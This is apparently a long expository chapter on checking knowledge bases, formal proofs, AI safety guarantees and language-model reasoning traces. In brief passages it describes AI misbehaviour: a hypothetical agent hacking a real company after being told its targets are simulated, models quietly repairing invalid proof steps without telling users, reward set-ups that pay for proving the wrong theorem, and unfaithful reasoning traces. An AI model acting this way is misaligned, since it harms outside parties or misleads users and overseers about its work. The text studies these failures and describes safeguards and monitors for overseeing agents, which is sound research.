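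Researchers studied the logical faults in this table in the 1980s, when companies began to rely on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, defined such faults in first-order logic and compared five programs that look for them, the oldest from Stanford in 1982. They treat an unreachable rule as redundant, since deleting it changes no answer.

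A checker can't find the contradiction without human help, because "may donate" and "must wait" are not formal opposites. Someone has to declare that nobody can receive both answers. Preece and colleagues give "male" and "pregnant" as an example of such a pair. If the experts forget to declare a pair, the checker misses the contradiction.

A person also has to decide what each finding means. Preece and colleagues call the faults anomalies, symptoms of probable errors, because some are harmless. A programmer may keep a redundant rule as a shortcut, for instance. But even a harmless duplicate deserves a warning, because someone may later correct one rule and miss the other. Whoever wrote rule 1 may have forgotten to add "and has no recent tattoo". Adding those words would end the clash between rules 1 and 3, but rule 2 would still produce the old advice for registered donors.

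A rule base can pass every logical check and still be false. If "may donate" and "must wait" are swapped throughout a repaired version of the donor rules, a blood bank following them would turn away the people it should accept. Yet the rules would have exactly as many contradictions, gaps and circles as before, because the checks depend only on how the terms are arranged. To find this error, someone has to compare the rules with the blood bank's policy or with medical evidence, which is why the source and date of each rule matter.

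### The cost of looking for contradictions

The programs of the early 1980s would have missed the contradiction in the donor rules, because rules 1 and 3 have different conditions. Preece and Shinghal's *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* reports that those programs looked for pairs of rules with equivalent conditions and contradictory conclusions. Later programs followed whole chains of rules, which found more faults but took much longer.

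Preece and Shinghal sort the checks by how long they take. Finding a condition that nothing can satisfy, such as a misspelt one, takes time roughly proportional to the number of rules. Comparing every rule with every other takes time proportional to the square of that number, so a base of 1,000 rules needs 499,500 comparisons. Following every chain means tracing about b^d paths, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. Three conditions per rule and ten rules per chain give 59,049 paths, and each further rule in the chain triples the number.

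These running times were manageable for the expert systems of that era. Preece and Shinghal ran their checker, COVER, on five real systems, including a fault-diagnosis system at Bell Canada and a health-planning system for the British health service. The simple checks took seconds. Following the chains took minutes or less on four of the systems and hours on the Bell Canada one.

The donor rules have only four yes-or-no inputs, so a program could try all 16 combinations. With forty inputs, there would be about 1.1 trillion. Trying every combination isn't possible in full first-order logic, which can make statements about every member of an unlimited domain, and consistency in that logic is undecidable. A systematic search for a proof of a contradiction will eventually succeed if the statements contain one, but it may run forever if they are consistent. Someone who has waited a month without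 a result can't tell whether the statements are consistent or the search just hasn't found the contradiction yet.

Engineers can avoid this by using a less expressive language. Description logics are restricted languages for describing classes of things and the relations between them. For the standard ones, a program can always decide whether a knowledge base is consistent, although the worst cases can take impractically long. But many description logics cannot define a home worker as someone who lives and works at the same place, because that requires stating that two relations lead to the same thing. Lenat and Marcus consider such languages too restrictive for a general system, which has to represent what one government hopes another believes about a third. They would rather use a language that can express almost anything and find other ways to make reasoning fast.

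### Cyc and SUMO

Cyc is the largest test of that choice. The project began in 1984, and Copeland's *CYC* gives its initial budget as US$50 million and its goal as a knowledge base containing a significant percentage of a twentieth-century Westerner's common sense. Lenat (1995) describes a plan for people to write a million axioms by hand so that the program could then learn more, since learning happens at the edge of what one already knows. People never stopped writing axioms by hand. Cyc had about 24.5 million assertions by 2017, according to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia.

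Cyc's builders checked each axiom by hand before entering it. They asked whether it was true by default, whether they could make it more general, and where it applied. Lenat and Marcus put the total labour at 2,000 person-years, which is about eight minutes for writing, generalizing and checking each of some 30 million assertions.

Generalizing made the work feasible. Cyc would have needed on the order of a hundred million rules such as "no moose is a mouse" to tell apart 10,000 kinds of living thing pair by pair. Its builders instead loaded the Linnaean classification and added one rule, which is to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. One general rule is far easier to audit than a hundred million specific ones, but a mistake in it affects many more conclusions.

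Cyc's builders divided it into contexts, also called microtheories, rather than trying to make the whole consistent. Lenat and Marcus count about 10,000 named contexts. Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* context, for example, but not in the real-world one. When a new assertion seemed to contradict an old one, a software tool alerted the person entering it, who would usually find that the two held in different years or places and move them to separate contexts. According to Knowledge (XXG), the statements in a microtheory that allow no exceptions must not contradict each other, but the knowledge base as a whole may contain contradictions.

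Dividing Cyc's knowledge base into contexts is a sensible way to handle statements that are true in one setting and false in another, and it limits the damage from a contradiction. But Cyc often takes P from one context and "if P then Q" from another, and then has to work out where Q holds. Ten thousand contexts make nearly 50 million pairs, so checking that each context is consistent leaves a great many combinations unexamined.

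Most of Cyc's assertions also have exceptions, even within one context. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, a person watches their daughter take her first step, and Cyc concludes that the person is smiling. The reasoning is logically sound, but it rests on premises that are only usually true, such as "people love their children". Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step depended on a different premise, and each premise independently held 99 per cent of the time, all hundred would hold only about 37 per cent of the time.

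Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and ranks them. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but in the example most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc ranks the more specific argument higher and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. A checker that treated every such conflict as an error would flag much of ordinary common sense.

Lenat and Marcus's best argument for Cyc is that it records every step of its reasoning and the source of every fact and rule it uses. Lucid, a company formed to sell the technology, used that record as a selling point. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the company's head describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that would select patients for clinical studies and show its reasoning for each choice. A doctor who disagreed with a selection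 could find the rule responsible. A language model could also give an explanation, but the doctor could not tell whether it described how the model had made the selection.

However, a complete record of reasoning is useful only if the reasoning finishes. Cyc's general theorem prover, which could in principle use everything in the knowledge base, was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out. Lenat reports that his team quietly switched it off in about 2013. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialized reasoners, each fast on a narrow class of problems. This was good engineering, but it leaves little hope of showing that the whole knowledge base is consistent, because searching tens of millions of expressive axioms for contradictions is the kind of task the general prover repeatedly failed to finish.

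In *Cyc*, Liu puts the project's cost at US$200 million and concludes that there is still no evidence of general intelligence. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes Liu's verdict that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Cyc never posted results on public benchmarks, and its known commercial uses relied on standard methods from expert systems and data integration. These shortcomings don't refute the case for recording sources, since a knowledge base can be auditable without being very intelligent. The project's secrecy, which Liu says made matters worse, is more damaging to that case because it kept outsiders from examining most of the audit trail that was supposed to justify trust.

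SUMO (the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology), another large hand-built collection of general axioms, is public. Researchers have run automatic theorem provers over it and found contradictions that its authors had missed. Each contradiction comes with a proof that lists the axioms involved, so the authors know where to look for the mistake. If a prover finds no contradiction in the time allowed, SUMO may still contain one.

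### When a premise changes

A knowledge base that was correct when checked can become incorrect without being edited, because the world changes. Truth maintenance, introduced earlier as reason maintenance, handles part of this problem. If a donor reports being a healthy adult, the program records "may donate" along with rule 1 and the two facts it used. If the donor then reports a fever, the program withdraws "healthy", finds that "may donate" has lost its support, and withdraws that too. It would keep "may donate" if another argument still supported it.

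This works only if someone tells the program which premise has failed. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, often keep a running list of messages with no links from conclusions to reasons. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) opens with an example. An agent helping Oma renew her passport checks her draft application and records that it is ready. She then edits a required field. The old message is still in the agent's context, the material it is working from. It is still true of the earlier draft, but it is no longer a reason to submit the application.

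To say exactly what has gone wrong, Alglave and Cousot separate three knowledge bases:

- Accepted domain knowledge holds the rules and facts by which someone would judge the claim, such as the current passport rules. The running system need not have access to all of it.
- Source-derived knowledge holds what the system has extracted from pages, files and tool results, and whatever follows from that. It may be wrong or out of date.
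- Effective knowledge holds the messages in the current context and what the system's rules derive from them.

Each of the three knowledge bases may support a claim, its negation, both, or neither. Supporting both does not make every other claim derivable, as it would in classical logic, because a knowledge base in this scheme derives only what its listed rules produce. A claim is reliable if a message asserts it, all three knowledge bases support it without also supporting its negation, and its source item supports that particular claim.

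In the passport example, a draft is ready if the picture is acceptable, the form is complete and Oma has confirmed it. All three hold for the first draft. Alglave and Cousot give the agent a deliberately faulty rule that ignores which draft a check was about, so its context also supports the claim that the second draft is ready:

| Knowledge base | "The first draft is ready" | "The second draft is ready" |
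|---|---|---|
| Effective | Supported | Supported |
| Source-derived | Supported | Neither |
| Accepted domain knowledge | Supported | Neither |

A neural component given this context might produce either message. The safeguard, a program that approves or blocks each step, would approve the first and block the second. An agent that consulted only its own context would have no reason to prefer either.

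Reliable claims alone are not enough to justify an action. The safeguard also checks that the evidence is current, that the right person has given permission, and that the specification allows the proposed change. After the edit, the old form check is stale and Oma has not confirmed the new draft. The agent needs new picture and form checks and a new confirmation before it can mark the application as ready.

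Suppose, though, that Oma edits the draft and nothing records the change. A safeguard that checks only the existing record cannot distinguish the edited draft from the unedited one, so it has to accept both or reject both. Alglave and Cousot prove more generally that a safeguard can be exactly right only if its observations differ between situations that call for different decisions. Longer reasoning about the old record cannot help, so the safeguard needs a new observation, in this case from a service that checks the current draft.

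A system can also create contradictions by storing too little detail. Suppose Oma has a clear scan and a blurred scan of her old passport, and the application stores both as the same thumbnail. The clear scan is usable and the blurred one isn't, but after merging them the system has support for calling the thumbnail both usable and unusable. A checker would report a contradiction in the facts, although the fault is in how the system represents them.

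Whoever builds the application must supply the framework's hardest inputs: the domain knowledge, the meaning of each message, the links between sources and claims, and the policy on what the system may do. Alglave and Cousot state that their framework neither produces nor checks these inputs, and that it does not interpret ordinary prose or describe human thinking. Their software computes what follows from the inputs, but the builder is responsible for ensuring that the facts are correct and the sources authentic.

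That is reasonable for passport renewal, where a government publishes the rules, but a general system has no complete body of accepted knowledge to serve as the standard. Alglave and Cousot offer a partial remedy that uses two knowledge bases as bounds. The smaller one certainly contains nothing unjustified, and the larger one certainly leaves out nothing justified. A system can rely on a claim if the smaller base supports it and the larger one does not support its negation. A system that can discuss anything would still have a great many unresolved claims.

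### Language models and substitutes for a knowledge base

A language model has no separate knowledge base to inspect. Training adjusts billions of numbers so that the model predicts text well, and what it learns about passports or blood donation is spread across those numbers. The model has no list of beliefs that someone could search for contradictions, and no record of each belief's source or date. A developer who learns that a rule has changed cannot simply delete the old rule and, with it, every conclusion that depended on it.

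People therefore check what goes into the model and what comes out. The simplest check is to ask the model for a source. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus described a physician who asked ChatGPT for a reference and received a convincing one, with a real journal and real authors' names, for an article that did not exist. Giving the model a search tool makes it easier to cite real documents. But a real document may not support the claim, and one that does may be wrong or out of date. Alglave and Cousot similarly argue that an agent's pointer to a source can show that the agent retrieved or cited it, but not that the source was current or authoritative, or that the agent interpreted it correctly.

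Another method is to ask related questions and see whether the answers agree. Lenat and Marcus found that ChatGPT first answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. They could tell without an outside source that at least one answer was wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it however the question is phrased, just as the donor rules are still consistent when their advice is swapped.

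The strictest substitute is to let a model make a factual claim only when it can prove the claim from a source. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, describes a system of this kind for questions about tables. It works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a formal goal in Lean.
2. Software tools read or calculate values from the table and record each result as evidence.
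3. The model proposes an answer and a proof that the answer follows from the evidence.
4. The Lean kernel checks the proof. If the kernel accepts it, the system labels the answer "verified"; if no proof succeeds within the allowed number of steps, the system abstains.

The proof also needs rules that connect the table to the world. A cell containing "alabama" means nothing by itself, so for each table someone has to approve the rule that treats certain cells as evidence about a state.

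The system answered all 120 questions in one test correctly. The same model with the same tools but no proof requirement got 114 right, and with only the table it got 107. The perfect score somewhat overstates the system's ability, because this test supplied the correct formal goals. When the models had to write the goals themselves, Anthropic's Sonnet got four of the 120 wrong and its Opus got two wrong.

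Ren also altered values in the tables to test whether models would follow the source or what they had learned in training. In sets of 20 questions, Sonnet followed the altered table 80 to 90 per cent of the time with the ordinary tools, and 50 to 80 per cent without tools. The proof-based system followed it every time. This is strong evidence that giving a model a source does not ensure that it uses the source. But because the altered values were false, the proof-based system verified answers that matched the table but were false. The system's guarantee does not cover corrupted data that passes its basic checks, or badly chosen rules for reading a table. Users can see exactly which table an answer depends on, but they still have to decide whether to trust that table.

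### Checking knowledge against the world

All these methods depend on people to supply the standard, whether it is the declared contradictions, the passport rules or the approved table. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2001 that this dependence is the central weakness of AI. In his view, a system can create and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. People cannot keep checking a knowledge base that grows larger than they can understand, and Cyc, which took 2,000 person-years of work, shows how large one can get.

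A system can verify a belief for itself if the belief predicts something the system can observe. Lenat and Marcus describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which Cyc did a little of this. Statistical analysis had linked many genetic mutations to diseases, but most of the links were noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis and implied that the patient would also have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which the researchers could look up in the patient database. If the levels were normal, something in the chain was wrong, even if its logic was valid.

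Sutton's demand is harder to meet for knowledge that makes no specific prediction. For example, a blood bank partly decides whether a tattooed donor must wait, so verifying the rule means asking the blood bank. A system also has to take contrary evidence seriously when it gets some, and reasoning well does not ensure that it will.

Suppose the people running a security test tell an AI agent that every computer it can reach is part of a simulation, but have connected it to the internet by mistake. The agent could reason competently from that premise and break into a real company's system. Because the premise is false, greater skill makes the agent more dangerous, unless it uses that skill to question the premise when it finds signs that the company is real.

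The agent has some reason at first to believe that it is in a simulation, because the people in charge said so. If it sees signs that this is false and carries on, it is like Jones, who took a bright disk for a flying saucer while remembering his daughter's luminous frisbee. In Alglave and Cousot's terms, the instructions support "this is a simulation", and the agent's observations support its negation. A safeguard that required support and no contrary evidence would withhold permission until someone had checked the connection.

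## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A correct proof establishes a formal statement, but the person who asked for it usually wanted to know something else, such as whether a sentence in ordinary language is true or whether a machine will behave safely. Someone has to translate that question into a formal language, a step called formalization. If the question is about the world, someone also has to describe the relevant part of the world mathematically. The proof covers neither step, so a mistake in either can lead to a correct proof of the wrong statement.

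Legendre's conjecture, for example, is that there is always a prime number between two consecutive squares. Between 4 and 9 there are two, 5 and 7. A natural formalization is:

∀ n ∈ ℕ, ∃ p such that p is prime and n² < p < (n + 1)²

The formula means that for every natural number n, some prime p lies between n² and (n + 1)². Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and the formula is false when n is 0 because no prime lies between 0 and 1. Mathematicians who state the conjecture don't mean to include that case. Unlike the Collatz "disproof" of July 2026, disproving this formula doesn't require a bug. Every sound kernel would accept the disproof, because the only fault is in the statement. Adding the condition n ≥ 1 fixes it.

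A slip can also make a statement too easy to prove. Suppose someone adding that condition types n < 0 instead. No natural number is below 0, so the "if" part is always false. An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the whole statement holds for every n. A prover would finish in seconds and appear to have settled a famous problem.

The definitions behind a statement can be wrong too. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a proof that mul x y = mul y x, which shows nothing about multiplication if "mul" does not mean multiplication. If "mul" added its inputs, the theorem would still be true. Library authors guard against wrong definitions by proving other facts that ought to hold. For instance, a proof that mul 2 3 = 6 would rule out addition, which gives 5.

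Comparator, the tool for checking untrusted Lean files, catches a prover that changes the statement, but only if a trusted person has first written the correct statement. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) warned other Lean users that the trusted person's statement can itself be wrong. In the discussion that followed, Timothy Chow thought the problem was manageable for well-known conjectures, where many people can examine one formal statement. He was much less hopeful about an ordinary lemma in a preprint, because the average referee would find it very hard to tell whether the Lean theorem matches the English one.

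### How often automatic formalization goes wrong

Language models now do much of this translation. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, compared their own system with 39 others on 771 theorems. They took 700 from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 71 from a textbook on bounded arithmetic. Each system received a theorem and its proof in English and had to write both in Lean. It had four attempts, and a theorem counted as a success if at least one attempt met the standard:

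| System | Lean file compiles | File also states the right theorem and proves it in full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, answering in one pass | 89.4% | 23.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent | 100.0% | 72.5% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100.0% | 79.8% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote Lean that compiled for about 711 of the 771 theorems but had the right meaning for only about 323 (41.9 per cent). Unfinished proofs don't explain the difference of nearly 400 theorems, because the score stays the same even if gaps in the proofs are allowed. Adding AIProver, a model trained specially for this work, reduced the failures to about one theorem in five. The combination did best in algebra, at 95 per cent, and worse in logic and the foundations of mathematics,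 at about 71 per cent.

The training explains part of the improvement. Developers usually reward such models when Lean accepts a file, so a model gets the full reward even if it proves the wrong theorem. Jana and colleagues instead compared each attempt with a Lean statement known to be correct, by trying to prove each from the other. If only one direction succeeds, the attempt is too strong or too weak. For example, the version of Legendre's conjecture that includes 0 is too strong, because it implies the correct version but does not follow from it. They gave a reward of 0.50 for an unfinished proof of the right theorem and 0.30 for a complete proof of a theorem that matched the correct one in neither direction.

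The 771 test theorems had no correct Lean version to compare with, so two language models acted as judges. Each compared the Lean with the Mizar original, and an English translation of the Lean with the English input. A file passed only if both judges accepted both comparisons. This test is strict, but language models can make the same mistakes. A model translating the faulty formula for Legendre's conjecture back into English might well write "between any two consecutive squares" because that is the usual wording. The error would then not show up in the English comparison. A language model had also written most of the English inputs from the Mizar files, and mathematicians' own prose may be harder to translate.

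Jana and colleagues also cite ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level statements. The best agent's formal versions compiled for 61.8 per cent of the statements and had the right meaning for 11.2 per cent. On a related test, FaithformBench, models often repaired an invalid step in an English proof without telling the user. A user checking their own argument would then get a valid Lean proof and wrongly conclude that the argument worked.

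### A verified program with two faults

Specifications for programs can leave out just as much. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, the version of zlib in which a programmer later found a buffer overflow, and proved that decompression restores the original data. Their theorem doesn't require compression to make files smaller, so a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip has compressed, and an attacker would send a file made by other means.

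The programmer removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, because signs that the code was verified might have led the agent to give up early. The agent ran nearly 106 million tests over about 19 hours. According to kirancodes.me, the tests exposed no memory faults in the verified code and two faults outside it.

One fault was in the archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. The agents had proved nothing about this part. The header of a 156-byte file can list its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The parser requested that much memory without checking the figure against the file's real size, and crashed. The standard unzip program makes this check. Another specification, with a proof that the parser met it, could have prevented the fault.

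The other fault, the buffer overflow, was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. It keeps sizes as 64-bit numbers, which wrap round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file header gives n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes, then copies in as much data as the file supplies. No theorem about lean-zip's own code could have ruled out this fault, because all such theorems assume that the runtime works.

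The lack of faults in the verified code is still impressive, since compression libraries written in C have had memory bugs for decades. But users can't tell from the label "verified" which parts the proofs cover. Avigad and colleagues show one way to make this clear in their verification of part of a system that lets people confirm on a blockchain that a program has run to completion. They chose to trust the code that gathers messages from different components, and stated that assumption as a hypothesis of the theorem, where any reader can find it.

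They also describe a way to reduce the number of definitions that people have to trust. Their theorem depends on a formal definition of the virtual machine that runs the program, and that definition could be wrong. In earlier work, they used the same definition to prove that certain compiled programs meet high-level specifications. Together, the two proofs lead from the blockchain encoding to the high-level specification. The definition of the machine appears in neither the encoding nor the specification, so people no longer have to trust that it describes the machine correctly.

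### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists debated these limits long before AI could write proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification would fail. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by discussing its proof, simplifying it, generalizing it and using it elsewhere, and that a program's verification can't gain credibility this way because it is too long and dull for anyone to read.

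They also raised what they called a fundamental logical objection. People's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so the step from one to the other "must necessarily be informal". Real requirements are also long and peculiar. The French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and nobody believed that any operating system's specification was complete. Finally, they argued that agreement between a program and its specification is worth something only if people derived the two independently. This matters more now that one AI system can write both. If the system misunderstands the request, it may put the same mistake into the program and the specification, and a proof would still confirm that they agree.

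The replies appeared six months later in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport objected that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, whatever a community thinks of it, and compared a program without a demonstration of its correctness to a conjecture. W. D. Maurer accepted the point about informal requirements but denied that it was fatal. He distinguished *program correctness*, whether a program meets its specification, from *specification correctness*, whether the specification is what the users wanted. Only the first can be proved. He wrote that a verified program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it shouldn't. Joshua Turner, who sided with the critics, argued that a machine-readable specification is itself a kind of program, so a verifier shows only that two encodings agree.

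De Millo and his co-authors answered that there was no objective evidence that verification was as effective as even casual testing. Such evidence now exists, and *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, cites some from work funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In that work, verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of which was a manned helicopter.

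The argument from social processes is much weaker now, because a sound kernel can check the Fermat proof even though nobody will ever read all of it. The argument about informal requirements still holds. If anything, people now need to discuss, restate and try out statements and definitions, as De Millo and his co-authors wanted them to do with proofs. This is feasible in mathematics, since the statement the Fermat agents had to prove took one line, but it is much harder with 3,000 pay rates.

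Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, worried less about the gap between a person's intention and a formal statement than about the gap between a model and the world. On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. The people assessing the threat thought an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and no counter-attack followed. A proof could have shown that the station's program raised the alarm whenever the radar signals met the designers' criteria, but the alarm would still have been false because the designers had not thought of the moon.

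Smith's explanation is that every program depends on a model, and a model has to leave things out to be usable. For example, some traffic lights detect vehicles by their metal, so they may miss a bicycle. But a program that changes the lights or launches a missile acts on the world itself, including whatever its model omits. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but Smith wrote that they had none of how models relate to the world.

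Three years later the philosopher James Fetzer developed a similar idea into an argument that program verification is impossible. His article, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, drew many angry letters. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute in 1989 in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. In Barwise's account, Fetzer accepts that people can prove things conclusively about an algorithm, because it is abstract. But a running program is part of a physical machine, he argues, and knowledge of physical machines is always uncertain, so no proof can guarantee what the machine will do.

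Three of Fetzer's critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, replied that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. They argued that if the difference ruled out verification, it would rule out physics too. Barwise thought that people working on program verification sometimes confuse a model with the thing modelled, and that Fetzer was clearer about the difference than his critics. A proof is about the model, and people can apply its conclusion to the machine only as far as the model fits. The same is true of all applied mathematics, including what engineers use for bridges, and Barwise considered models of computers better than most.

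Barwise's answer seems right, and it also shows when to worry about whether a model fits. Models of computers fit well because engineers design logic gates to behave like the mathematics. Models of the moon, a patient or a crowd lack that assurance because nobody designed those things to match the mathematics.

### Proposals for AI with proved guarantees

Some researchers want to extend proofs from programs to the effects of AI on the world. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI should do the difficult work of writing programs and finding proofs, while people rely only on small, simple checkers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, divides the task into three parts:

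- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The specification states which effects are acceptable. Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing.
- The verifier checks a certificate, meaning evidence that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

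A heating system gives a simple example of a model, a specification and a certificate. Let x be the number of degrees by which a room differs from its target temperature. Suppose the model is that the controller halves x every minute, and the specification is that x stays between −4 and 4. The certificate can be the function V(x) = x². After a minute V is x²/4, which is never larger than x², so a room that starts within 4 degrees of the target stays within 4 degrees. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. Finding one for a power grid may be extremely hard, but checking a proposed one is much easier, so an untrusted AI system can do the search.

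Real rooms don't obey the equation that the proof assumes. If someone opens a window, x can jump by 10 degrees, even though the proof is still correct. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI systems that control physical machines, says more generally that guarantees hold only relative to the specification and the system model. It finds small, stable requirements, such as speed limits and the boundaries of a robot's workspace, easier to specify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research priorities but notes that they are still hard to build.

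*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a certifiable general system needs models of the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. It argues that developers must build these models with symbolic methods or established software engineering, because nobody has a tractable theory of what a neural network will do. This would be a task like Cyc's, with the added requirement that people can prove things about the result.

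Supporters of the approach have two good answers. First, a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose draughts and sunshine can change the room's temperature by up to 2 degrees a minute, in either direction and in any pattern. A room that starts within 4 degrees will be within 4/2 + 2 = 4 degrees a minute later, so the guarantee holds without a weather forecast. Ammann wants models that can handle both known probabilities and cases where nobody can assign one.

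Second, a system can watch for signs that its model has failed. If the temperature jumped by 10 degrees, something outside the model must have happened, and a monitor that detected the jump could hand control to a simpler backup. Ammann's plan includes such monitors, and also combinations of a main controller, a monitor and a backup that engineers certify as a whole. A backup helps only if it works in the new conditions and takes over in time. A backup heater has minutes to do so, but a backup for the missile-warning systems that Smith worried about would have had only seconds.

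A third idea is for the system to learn its own model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model through experience while building a symbolic version of it for formal analysis. It cites research in which developers can measure the error the simplified model introduces. Such measurements are useful where the agent has experience, but the trouble at Thule came from something nobody had yet seen the system encounter.

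The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. The 2024 plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in physical systems such as power grids, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". Both parts have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained that AI had improved faster than he expected. He cancelled a competition to develop specialized AI for proof work because he expected ordinary frontier models to have most of the necessary skills soon. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and verification.

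ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for systems in which software controls physical processes. According to its current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, £22 million now goes to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, and Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither cites the difficulty of modelling the physical world, but the programme has moved its main demonstrations to computers, where Barwise thought models fit best.

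Work on physical systems continues on a smaller scale. Modeling such systems may take considerable effort; one team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. For subjects such as climate and epidemics, where the causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that researchers may have to verify consistency rather than correctness. They could then show that the parts of a climate model agree with one another, but would still need observations to find out whether the model matches the climate.

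Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will have to put most of their trust in the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore funding tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how the people affected by a system can help decide which risks are acceptable. In 1985, Smith asked whether a "correct" defence system should satisfy the intention of the public, the president, or the technician who wrote the code. A firewall's owner can decide which connections it should block, but a general system that advises millions of people has no single owner who can decide this way, and its users would disagree about what the specification should require.

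## Can a language model's written reasoning be checked?

Few of the questions people ask a language model become formal statements. The model writes a reasoning trace in ordinary language, then an answer. Checking the trace means determining whether its steps are correct (validity) and, separately, whether it describes what produced the answer (faithfulness).

A trace can be valid or faithful without being both. Suppose someone asks a model for 15 per cent of 240 but has accidentally left the answer, 36, in the prompt. The model copies the 36, then writes that 10 per cent is 24, 5 per cent is 12, and the total is 36. Every step is valid, but the trace is unfaithful because the model would have answered 36 even if the arithmetic had given a different result. Now suppose another model gets the same question without the answer in the prompt, miscalculates 5 per cent as 14, and answers 38. Its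 trace is invalid but faithful, because the error in the trace caused the wrong answer.

Neither property is visible from the answer alone. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that accuracy scores give researchers little help in working out why a model succeeds or fails. One of their examples, from a widely used test, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody could derive the name "appeal to ignorance" from the question, so there is no reasoning to check, and a correct answer probably shows that the model remembered the term.

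### Four criteria for a step

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to grade traces. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort them under four criteria:

- *Groundedness*: the step agrees with the question and any documents supplied with it. If a document says that the drummer Buddy Rich was born in New York, a step that puts his birth in Chicago is ungrounded.
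- *Validity*: the step contains no error of inference or calculation. Some researchers require it to follow from earlier steps, while others require only that it not contradict them.
- *Coherence*: earlier steps have supplied what this one needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing has explained where the 42 came from.
- *Utility*: the step helps to reach the correct answer. If the task is to make 24 from 4, 5, 6 and 7, adding 5 and 7 is useful, because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24.

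A step can meet some of these criteria and fail others. If a trace leaves out a line of algebra, the next line may be incoherent but still valid, since a reader could deduce it from what came before. Coherence also depends on the reader. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which one group of researchers marked as a necessary step and another did not.

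Validity and utility differ most often on hard problems, where a model may guess the right answer after a faulty argument. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a finding that 51.8 per cent of correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, had invalid traces. A user who accepted those traces as explanations because the answers were right would have been wrong about half the time.

Models with the same accuracy can also differ in the quality of their traces. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that anyone can download and had another language model grade each model's most confident traces. Two of the nine solved 63.6 per cent of the problems in one mathematics test, but their traces scored 16.5 points apart on a 100-point scale. The grades are rough. On the underlying five-point scale, the grader came within one point of human annotators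 78 per cent of the time, and one point is a lenient margin. Still, a gap of 16.5 points is hard to explain by rough grading alone.

(Many researchers, Pathak and colleagues among them, include internal consistency under "faithfulness". Here the word refers only to whether a trace reports what produced the answer.)

### Why long traces are hard to check

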